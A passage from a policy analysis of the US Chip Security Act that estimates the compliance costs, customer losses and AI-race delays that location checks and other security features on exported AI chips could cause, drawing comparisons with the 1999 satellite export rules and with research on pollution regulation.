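The same method would help with data centres that have no internet connection, an objection the trade associations raised. The bill lets the owners of such sites use inspections or certification instead of a location check. These alternatives would take staff time, while software does the job elsewhere at almost no cost, and military or intelligence customers might refuse to let inspectors in.

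Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, which could prevent owners from reporting on their machines to a company in California. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain in the draft rule how companies can comply in those countries. Most of this would be legal work that a company does once for each country. The government record could create more work than it appears to, because Commerce could include chips that companies exported before the Act. Designers would then have to find the current owners of machines that a distributor may have resold twice.

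### False alarms

A badly written reporting rule could cost more than the location checks themselves. Chips stop answering for many innocent reasons, and the most common may be that they break. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip use gives a sense of the numbers. For a million exported chips:

1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 failures an hour, or about 175,000 a year

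Technicians fix many of these with a restart. If one in ten stopped the chip from reporting for longer than the rule allows for repairs, there would still be about 17,500 unexplained absences a year. If each took an hour to investigate, the work would occupy ten people full time. They would cost $2.4 million a year, at the $240,000 per person that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for the bureau's staff. That is about 0.01% of the value of the chips, which would be worth $25 billion at Burga's price of $25,000 each.

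If companies passed all these cases of broken chips on to the government, the bureau's ten new employees would spend their whole year on them and have no time to look for smugglers. Companies might well pass on every case to protect themselves, because breaching the Act would count as breaching export-control law, which can bring criminal penalties.

Supporters play down this risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the committee version that Rehman quotes requires a report whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that the chip has not been diverted. A chip that does not respond could therefore trigger a report without any evidence of a crime. The June text makes the reporting duty optional, so Commerce could set a stricter threshold for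 reports or leave the duty out.

Software could filter out most false alarms before anyone saw them. AI servers usually hold eight or more chips, and smugglers normally move whole servers. If one chip stops responding while the other seven in its server still respond from Malaysia, it has probably failed. If all eight stop responding for a week while the rest of the building stays online, someone should investigate. A rule that required reports on servers or sites would therefore be cheaper than one that counted chips, and would probably catch more smuggling.

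### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to spend no more than $214 million a year on supplying information, most of which it thinks they would already have. That estimate excludes the price of the mechanisms. For comparison, Commerce has estimated in notices about its ordinary export-licence form that each application takes about half an hour. That covers filling in the form but not the time a company spends finding out who its customers really are.

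Even the full $214 million would be small for Nvidia, the industry's largest company. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua. At that rate, it would take in $214 million in about four hours.

Even the compliance costs that recur would be small relative to Nvidia's revenue. Setting up landmark servers, writing the software and working out the legal position in each country are mostly one-time tasks. Adapting the firmware and testing its security would recur with every new chip, and inspections and reports would recur every year. Ansari reports an estimate that the landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Petrie and Aarne's highest figure for developing flexHEG, their much more ambitious design, is $100 million. If Nvidia had to spend that much on each generation and released a new one every year, the cost would be about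 0.02% of its revenue at the current rate.

Delays would cost much more. A rule that held up all of Nvidia's sales for one day would push back about $1.3 billion of revenue, 13 times that $100 million. The real loss would be smaller, because Nvidia would eventually make most of those sales, and if only one new chip were delayed, buyers would still have the previous generation in the meantime. Even so, lawmakers should probably accept more spending on testing, or on staff to approve mechanisms quickly, if it prevents even a short interruption.

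Companies would also bear part of the expense without the Act. Nvidia already checks some customers' sites after delivery, and its November programme added a chief compliance officer and a national-security team. It is also applying a Commerce rule of 16 November on remote access to chips through foreign data centres. A fair estimate of the mandate's cost would include only what companies must do beyond these existing measures. For Nvidia, that may mainly mean extending Fleet Intelligence to more customers.

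Smaller companies have more reason to worry, because many of these costs don't depend on company size. A $5 million compliance programme would be negligible for Nvidia but would take 2.5% of revenue at a chip designer with sales of $200 million. Such a designer might also have no equivalent of Fleet Intelligence and too few customers to spread the cost of landmark servers. Shared servers, open-source software and Commerce's power to set different requirements for different companies would all help. Without these measures, a mandate could give Nvidia an advantage over smaller American competitors.

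## Do one-sided rules cost an industry its customers?

A security feature that costs almost nothing to run could still hurt American chipmakers by driving away customers. If foreign buyers distrust chips that report their location, they will buy fewer. The chipmaker would then earn less and spend less on research, so its next chip would be weaker than it otherwise would have been. American AI developers depend on these chips, so they would eventually have less computing power, but only if every earlier step happens.

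The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, has made this argument against the Chip Security Act since at least September 2025. In a letter to the leaders of Congress that month, ITI (2025) predicted that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free". ITI's Mike Flynn repeated the argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* in March 2026, the week before the House committee took up the bill. He accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but he objects to a government mandate. He thinks it would make American technology look controlled by Washington, and that allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private.

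Flynn calls the allies' present worries about American technology unfounded, but such worries can still prevent sales. His argument about workload verification, which the committee's version of the bill mentioned as a possibility, is stronger. A bank in Oslo may accept Nvidia knowing where its chips are but object strongly to anyone checking what they are computing. TechNet, another trade group, raises a related concern about data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders.

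In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they fear American control through its software and partly because of rising costs. CSIS also cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, which drove some buyers to foreign products. But Clipper's back door let officials read private messages, whereas a location check reveals only where a machine is.

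A third case is closer because it involves AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Nvidia denied that they could. No law required such features at the time, so discussion alone gave Beijing an argument against the chips. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and those companies kept ordering Nvidia's hardware by the million. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would react.

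Nvidia's new checks on overseas cloud providers, which IANS reported, may soon provide better evidence. If many of those providers switch to Huawei in 2027, ITI's prediction will look much stronger. If they stay, ITI could still argue that customers accept checks by Nvidia that they would resent if the US government imposed them, although Nvidia's software can also support US government audits.

AI developers disagree about the bill. In September 2026 ITI asked Congress to drop the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic left the association in protest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the objection were right, Anthropic would be among those harmed, because it needs the best chips it can get. But it also competes with Chinese developers that these measures would restrict, so it has its own interest in supporting the bills. ITI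 describes its opposition as a consensus of its members, but states in its 2025 letter that the letter does not give any one company's position.

### Could the checks win customers?

Supporters of the Act predict the opposite effect on sales. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, officials who can't tell where chips end up must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes honest buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If officials can verify where chips are, they can approve more sales at the same risk. The bill's sponsors similarly said in the March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) that new methods against diversion would "open new markets" for American companies.

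Companies that sell tracking technology have a commercial interest in this argument. GeoComply, which sells location verification, co-wrote *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls to the Artificial Intelligence Age* (2026), which urges Congress to pass the Act. A mandate would create customers for GeoComply even if it didn't help Nvidia sell more chips.

The argument is plausible for countries where fear of smuggling holds up licences. It hardly applies to a buyer in Norway, who can already get chips easily and for whom tracking would be the only change. It also depends on officials relaxing the controls in return, which the June text of the bill does not require.

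### The satellite rules of 1999

The American satellite industry has already faced similar rules. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. American companies joined the investigation, and officials in Washington feared that the companies' advice had helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From March 1999, American manufacturers needed the government's permission even for many technical discussions with foreign customers.

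In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space took advantage of the rules by marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no American parts that fell under them. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Alcatel's share of the market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. It also reports that in 2003 Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly for fear that the rules would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada, tired of the paperwork, also bought a satellite from Astrium.

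The American share of the market fell, but the size of the drop depends on the measure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which draws on a Commerce Department survey of the industry, gives three.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
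| The same, high-orbit satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The last row is probably the fairest guide because it covers only satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day. The second row also includes the large fleets of small, low-orbit satellites that companies such as Iridium launched in the late 1990s. American manufacturers built most of those fleets, so their share was bound to fall once the launches ended. The last row shows a fall of ten percentage points, about half the fall in the other two.

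About half of the fall in revenue share came in 1999–2001, but customers must have ordered most of the satellites launched in those years before the rules changed. These figures count manufacturers' revenue in the year of launch, and a satellite often takes at least three years to get from order to launch, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a CSIS commentary (Hoffner, 2020). The first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005.

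Figures for new orders avoid this delay, and they fit the industry's account better. According to Flight International, American manufacturers won 13 orders for communications satellites in 2000 and European ones won 16. That gave the Americans 45% of the market, compared with a ten-year average of 75%. But with only 29 orders that year, each order made up more than three percentage points of the market, so a few large customers could have produced much of the drop.

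### What the rules cost the satellite makers

According to the 2007 survey, complying with the rules cost the industry an average of $49 million a year from 2003 to 2006. Companies also reported losing $588 million a year in foreign sales, 12 times as much. Those lost sales were only about 1% of the industry's revenue, because most of its work was for American customers, but they were equal to about 17% of its foreign sales.

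Most of these losses came from delay. The government refused less than 1% of the licence applications, but the average wait for permission to give a foreign customer technical help rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Small suppliers suffered most. Compliance cost the largest companies about 1% of their foreign sales and the makers of simpler parts 6–8%.

A larger survey several years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), found similar complaints. It covered 2009–12 and drew answers from 3,780 organisations, 995 of which had used the export system. About a third of those 995 reported lost sales, totalling between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years. Most put their own losses at under $2 million. Of all respondents, 257 said the rules had encouraged foreign customers to avoid American parts, but only 19 said they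 had moved production or research abroad.

Both surveys relied on companies that wanted looser rules and so had a reason to blame the existing ones for lost sales. But the 2007 figure also leaves out contracts that companies never had a chance to bid for. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That averages about $2 billion a year, more than three times the yearly loss companies reported in 2007.

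The fall in sales had other causes too. The telecommunications boom collapsed just after the rules changed, and Iridium and another American satellite operator, Globalstar, went bankrupt. European governments were also investing directly in their satellite makers. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008) studied export controls for the Defense Department in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*. They could not make a compelling case that the controls explained the lost market share, and thought stronger foreign competitors and the industry's normal ups and downs explained it better. But they warned against dismissing the companies' concerns, because the longest delays were too recent to show in the data.

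The satellite record shows little sign of the next step in the argument, that lost sales lead to less research. American space companies increased their spending on self-funded research from $965 million in 2003 to $1,271 million in 2006, a rise of 32%. Smaller companies spent an especially large share of their sales on it, apparently to stay competitive. But by 2007 American manufacturers had not introduced a new basic model of communications satellite since 1999, while European manufacturers had introduced three in five years.

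### Did the customers come back?

In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade expert William Reinsch said, "This is market share that is permanently lost." Two years later the American share of manufacturing revenue reached 69%, higher than before 1999, although the rules were still in force. Revenue lags behind orders, so customers had probably already placed many of the orders that produced this revenue when Reinsch spoke.

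Hoffner takes the recovery as evidence that people had exaggerated the damage. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the revenue figures, which come from the Satellite Industry Association, include government satellites as well as commercial ones. A few expensive Pentagon satellites could therefore raise the American share even if no foreign customers came back.

The State Department found that the best-selling ITAR-free satellite model contained American parts whose makers had failed to get the necessary licences, so it had never been free of the rules. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, gave up the ITAR-free product line. According to SpaceNews, the company blamed the State Department for trying to bring even the smallest parts under the rules.

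Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's rules, but the change took effect only in November 2014, after manufacturers had spent more than 15 years under the stricter system. American satellites still could not go to China, which Hoffner considers the main market for ITAR-free satellites, so the reform did not test whether Chinese customers would have returned.

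### What pollution rules did to industry

For decades, economists have studied the similar question of whether strict environmental rules drive factories to places with weaker ones. The better studies compare similar factories or industries that faced different rules. Simply comparing strict and lax countries would mislead, because they also differ in wages, skills and much else.

In 2002, Michael Greenstone studied the US Clean Air Act, which imposes tougher rules on polluting plants in counties that fail national air-quality standards. He found that between 1972 and 1987 those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, compared with counties that met the standards. That was roughly 3% of American manufacturing jobs at the time. The national loss was smaller, because some of the work only moved to another county, which his method counts as a loss in one place and a gain in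 the other.

Other economists looked for production that had moved abroad. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor compared 130 American industries between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, these higher costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals subject to the tougher air rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%.

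Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that the harm was real but small compared with the effects of transport costs, worker quality and closeness to customers. It fell mainly on a few industries that use a lot of energy and can't easily pass on the cost, such as basic metals and cement.

The economics of AI chips are very different from those of cement. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs, and complying with the Chip Security Act would cost it a tiny share of its sales. Judging by the evidence from pollution rules, a cost that small would drive away very few customers. But buyers of governed chips have to live with the governance feature, whereas steel buyers rarely care whether the steelworks had a filter on its chimney. The pollution studies therefore offer little evidence about the effects of distrust, for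 which the satellite case is a better guide.

### What carries over to AI chips

According to Hoffner, American satellites were under arms-export rules for most of the period from 1976 to 1999, yet American manufacturers dominated the market. Customers began to complain loudly, and to leave, when European companies could offer satellites of similar quality. This suggests that the risk to Nvidia depends mostly on how good the alternatives to its chips are.

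For now, buyers who want to avoid tracking would have to accept a worse chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Huawei's founder admitting that the company's chips are a generation behind American ones. CSIS thinks that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could also gain by appearing neutral, but none of them yet sells AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's. The danger of losing customers will grow as Huawei catches up, which is a reason to write the rules so that Washington can loosen them quickly. If officials use the annual review and waiver in the June text, they could loosen the rules in less than the 15 years it took to change the satellite rules.

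A chip mandate would also work differently from ITAR. Satellite customers left largely because they had to wait for permission. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need licences, and a location check adds no new round of approvals. If the checks persuaded officials to grant licences faster, customers would wait less than they do now. But if officials had to approve each company's security mechanism and fell behind, chip makers could lose customers to delays, as the satellite makers did.

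Washington may also make ungoverned chips less attractive, as it did with ITAR-free satellites. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A data-centre owner who bought Huawei chips to avoid American control might therefore still be subject to it.

The difficulty of switching chips protects Nvidia for now, but it could also make lost customers harder to win back. An airline or broadcaster can rent capacity on a European satellite one year and an American one the next, but AI engineers write and tune their programs for one company's chips, and moving those programs to another company's chips can take months. Few customers would go to that trouble over a location check. But a country that did build its data centres and train its engineers around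 Huawei might not come back to Nvidia when Congress changed the law.

While chips are scarce, a chipmaker that loses one customer can sell to another. Suppose a company in Malaysia cancels an order for 10,000 Nvidia chips and buys 10,000 from Huawei. Nvidia can sell its chips to someone else, perhaps an American developer who has been waiting for them. Huawei has to fill the order with chips that would otherwise have gone to Chinese developers. Unless those developers rent the Malaysian machines, the switch slightly improves the American position in the race, at least for a while.

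The effect could become significant, though Huawei can't yet supply its own country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. The output figure is probably out of date, and ITI cites press reports that China planned to triple its production. Once Chinese factories make more chips than Chinese companies want, every foreign customer who leaves Nvidia will help Huawei grow. If American chips also become plentiful, Nvidia will no longer have other buyers waiting.

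Even then, Nvidia would have to lose a great many customers before it had to cut research. If distrust cost it 5% of its revenue, it would lose about $23 billion in sales and $17 billion in gross profit a year, based on its latest quarter, but it would still have about $330 billion in gross profit. CSIS expects designing a leading AI chip to cost more than $700 million. That figure does not cover all of Nvidia's research, but it suggests that a lack of money is not holding back the company's next chip.

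A 5% loss would also be far more than the satellite record suggests. If chipmakers' lost sales were 12 times their compliance costs, as satellite makers reported, and compliance cost $214 million a year, the Congressional Budget Office's upper limit, they would lose about $2.6 billion in sales a year. That is less than 0.6% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for chips, but it would have to be about nine times as high to produce the 5% loss.

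Losing customers can strengthen a foreign rival as well as shrink the research budget at home. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with military uses. They compared Chinese firms that bought the restricted products with firms that bought similar products the rule didn't cover. The firms that lost access increased their research spending by 49% and their patents by 41%. They had little choice, because Washington had cut off their supply. A buyer who can still get Nvidia's best chips, with a location check attached, has much less reason to pay for developing a rival chip.

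Distrust could more plausibly lead to weaker chips at a small American designer. A young company that depends on a few customers in the Gulf could lose the money for its next chip if one of them switched to Huawei, and it might not have other buyers waiting. American AI developers would then have fewer alternatives to Nvidia, which could mean higher prices and slower progress, but they would still have Nvidia's chips.

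## How much of a lead would a given cost take away?

A developer that loses 13% of its computing speed falls behind by the time it takes to reach the level it would otherwise have had, not by 13%. That time is short because computing power and algorithms improve so fast. Estimating it requires knowing how quickly the whole field is advancing.

### From lost speed to lost days

The usual measure is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method lets a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, its effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips.

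Suppose effective compute grows G-fold a year and a feature takes a share s of throughput. The developer is left with 1 − s times what it would have had. After d years, growth has made up the missing factor:

G<sup>d</sup> = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Solving for d and converting to days gives:

delay in days = 365 × ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln G

If G and s stay the same, so does the delay. A developer that is permanently 13% slower reaches each milestone the same number of days late, whether that milestone comes this year or in five years.

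The hardware part of G is fairly well known. *Trends in AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5× a year since 2020. Software is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Multiplying the two central figures gives G = 50. Using the ends of the software interval instead gives 10 and 250.

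There is a good argument for setting G below 50. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale. Replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small experiment, but by a factor of 26 in one that used 30 times as much computing. A developer with less computing gains less from such improvements. It can also run fewer experiments to find new ones, and experiments use most of the computing at AI laboratories. In the extreme case, where all progress depends on computing power, a developer that lost 13% of its computing would be where an unburdened one was about a month earlier, when it had 13% less. The right value for G would then be 5.

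The table uses 5 as the cautious value, 10 as an intermediate value and 50 as the central value. The first three losses come from the confidential-computing benchmarks, and the last is an illustrative figure for a large cluster with a slow encrypted network.

| Throughput lost | Where the figure comes from | Delay at G = 5 | At G = 10 | At G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Well-tuned inference | 7 days | 5 days | 3 days |
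| 13% | Training on eight chips | 32 days | 22 days | 13 days |
| 32% | The slowest training test on eight chips | 87 days | 61 days | 36 days |
| 50% | Hypothetical network bottleneck | 157 days | 110 days | 65 days |

A location check uses about 1/100,000 of a chip's time. At G = 5, that sets a developer back by about three minutes. Under a rule that covered only exported chips, an American laboratory that lost 0.4% of its total computing would be set back by less than a day.

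If a developer has already fixed the size of a training run, a 13% loss of throughput would lengthen it from 90 days to 103.

### Buying the lost computing back

A developer with enough money could avoid the delay by buying more chips. To make up for losing a fraction s of its computing, it would need 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many chips, which is 3% more for a 3% loss, 15% more for 13% and 47% more for 32%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year, at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If a feature slowed all of that computing by 13%, the company could avoid falling behind by spending about $6 billion more a year.

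While chips are scarce, though, a developer can get 15% more of them mainly by outbidding another, and Western developers could not all do that if a mandate slowed them all at once. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so it will be 15% higher in about eight weeks, but developers were already counting on that growth. Any chips beyond that would have to come from factories with spare capacity.

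Power is another limit, because 15% more chips need roughly 15% more electricity, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Long notice would therefore make a feature that greatly slows chips much less of a setback. A developer that knew two years ahead how much speed it would lose could plan larger sites, but three months' notice would leave it no time to build them before the deadline.

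Chip supply also affects G. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales, partly because developers have put a larger share of their chips into each run and trained for longer. They can't do either indefinitely. If training compute growth slowed to 2.5× a year, a 13% loss would set a developer back 55 days instead of 32, assuming no software progress. With tenfold software progress, the delay would be 16 days instead of 13.

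### If a new chip arrives late

A late chip costs less time than its own delay, because developers keep improving their algorithms and buying the previous generation while they wait. Suppose the computing that a dollar buys grows h-fold a year, and a mandate delays new chips by D days. The developer then gets the performance per dollar of D days earlier, and progress slips by about:

D × ln h ÷ ln G

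*Trends in AI* puts h at 1.49 since 2023. A six-month delay to a chip would therefore shorten the lead by about 45 days at G = 5 and 19 days at G = 50, the same as a feature that takes 18% of throughput. Delaying a chip to add a feature could easily shorten the lead more than running the feature would.

By the same formula, a four-month wait for new masks after a fault in a security circuit would shorten the lead by about 30 days at G = 5. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, the average loss would be three days.

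These figures treat all of a developer's chips as new, which overstates the loss for anyone with a large existing fleet. But they also assume that price-performance improves smoothly, when it actually improves in spurts. According to Epoch AI, it barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over. Suppose a developer planned to get half its computing from a new chip that provided twice as much computing per dollar as the old one. If it had to spend the same money on the old chip, it would have 25% less computing than planned, which would set it back 65 days at G = 5 and 27 days at G = 50. Most of that loss would disappear once the developer could buy and install the new chip, while an overhead lasts as long as the feature is on.

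### If the rival uses governed chips too

What matters in a race is the ratio between the two sides' computing. If a share m of the rival's computing runs on chips with the same feature, the rival loses ms of its total and the West's relative compute changes by the factor:

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ms)

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7.2 to 1. A 13% loss that only the American side bore would reduce it to 6.3 to 1. If a third of China's computing bore the same loss, the ratio would be 6.5 to 1. (These are shares by location. Companies from each country also use chips elsewhere.)

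If both sides progress at the same rate, the lead shrinks by 365 × ln((1 − ms)/(1 − s)) ÷ ln G days, where m is the share of China's computing that governed chips supply. At G = 5 and s = 13%, the lead shrinks by 32 days if China uses no governed chips and by 22 days if they supply a third of its computing. Much of the debate is about whether Chinese developers would share the burden, but in this example that changes the result by only about ten days. m may well be close to zero, because chips that China already owns have no mandated feature and a smuggled chip with a location check still runs at full speed.

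### If the feature stops smuggling

A feature can also keep chips from reaching China. If the West loses a share s of its computing, and the feature prevents diversion that would have supplied a share d of China's, the ratio of Western to Chinese computing is multiplied by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − d). The West gains relative to China whenever d is larger than s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that chips with the total computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

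Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first adds up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which total 282,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's unofficial market by the amount each one sells. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. The first method's central assumption is that outsiders have noticed only about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10–80%. Two cases also account for about 250,000 of the 282,000. One is the Super Micro prosecution. The other concerns about 50,000 chips that were imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, but were missing from Nvidia's count of its equipment. Nobody has proved that those chips went to China.

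Other estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. That would be 10% (range 1–40%) of the training compute that China acquired that year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100 equivalents. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

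The break-even point also depends on the total computing available to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8–4.8 million. The estimate includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is a stricter test of the feature than a count of chips inside China would be.

| Throughput lost by the West | Diversion the feature must prevent (H100 equivalents) | As a share of the 660,000 estimate |
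|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28 | 0.004% |
| 3% | 84,000 | 13% |
| 13% | 364,000 | 55% |
| 32% | 896,000 | More than all of it |

A location check would therefore make up for its lost speed if it kept four ordinary eight-chip servers out of China. A feature that slowed chips by 13% would have to prevent more than half of the estimated smuggling. It probably wouldn't prevent any, since encrypting a cluster's traffic or verifying its training runs does not show where a missing chip has gone. Supporters of workload verification can't use smuggling to justify its overhead unless they combine it with a location check or a licence, and then those features, which have less overhead, would be preventing the smuggling.

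The benefit would take time to appear because no check can recover the chips already in China. Suppose that, without a check, smugglers would supply a third of China's new computing, and the total there would grow 2.5-fold a year, like worldwide chip sales. After one year, 60% of the total would be new. A perfect check would therefore cut the total by 20%, and a check that stopped half of the smuggling would cut it by 10%. The 10% cut would set Chinese developers back by about 24 days at G = 5, or ten days at G = 50. Even if smugglers got past the check 99 times out of 100, the delay at G = 5 would be about 11 hours, compared with three minutes for Western developers.

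Some would-be buyers of smuggled chips would rent computing abroad instead, which would reduce these benefits. Smuggling may also be falling. Epoch AI notes that Washington has loosened some controls and that investigators have disrupted several large operations. But the break-even point for a location check is so low that neither change would affect the comparison much.

### How long is the lead?

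Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to eight, depending on the tests and on which Chinese models they include.

The US government's estimate is near the top of the range. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, much as examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which developers could not have prepared their models for.

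The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models trail by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a reasonable substitute for the one between the countries, although it would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company kept a better model closed.

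Over a longer period, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, it put the gap at four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. Leading models would take about seven months to gain eight points at their long-run pace of 14 points a year, so the four-month and eight-point figures are consistent if those models have recently improved faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

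*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the smallest recent gap. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because another 29 days passed. A lag measured on the day of a release therefore shows a rival at its closest.

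China seems to be further behind in cyberattack ability. In a joint test by the British and American governments, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, as reported by Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on tests of GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

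Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, said in April that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in scores can still reflect a long delay, particularly on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on one mathematics test, where the best American model got 100%. On a private programming test, DeepSeek got 44% and the American model got 78%.

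All these figures compare publicly available models. American laboratories may have better unreleased ones, in which case their true lead is longer.

The next table shows what share of the lead each loss would use up, for both the short estimate of the lead (93 days) and the long one (eight months). It assumes that the West bears the whole loss and that the feature prevents no smuggling.

| Throughput lost | 93-day lead, G = 5 | 93-day lead, G = 50 | 8-month lead, G = 5 | 8-month lead, G = 50 |
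|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| 13% | 34% | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| 32% | 94% | 39% | 36% | 15% |
| 50% | 169% | 70% | 65% | 27% |

A 3% loss is smaller than the gap between any two of these estimates of the lead, and nobody could detect its effect on the race. A 13% loss is noticeable but would not change who is ahead. The objection becomes serious at 32% or 50%, because on cautious assumptions a loss that large could erase nearly all of a short lead, or more than all of it. A government that required today's confidential mode for every large training run would risk such a loss, because the mode's overhead at that scale is unknown.

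### Does the formula fit the evidence?

China provides a rough check on the formula because its developers already work with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the difference at about tenfold. Under the formula, a tenfold shortage causes a delay of 17 months at G = 5 and seven months at G = 50. The seven-month delay matches the average gap since 2023.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese developers can make up for some of their shortage by copying published methods and by *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). If this made their computing go three times as far, the remaining shortage would be 3.3-fold, and the formula would give a delay of nine months at G = 5 and four at G = 50. Both values of G would then fit the observed gaps. The check suggests that the formula gives delays of about the right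 size, but we can't use it to tell which column of the tables to trust.

The difference in computing between American and Chinese developers has probably not changed much over the years, and neither has the gap in capabilities. This supports the prediction that a constant handicap produces a constant delay. Distillation also weakens the case for worrying about small overheads, because if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, a delay to those models delays the Chinese ones a little too.

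### When AI speeds up AI research

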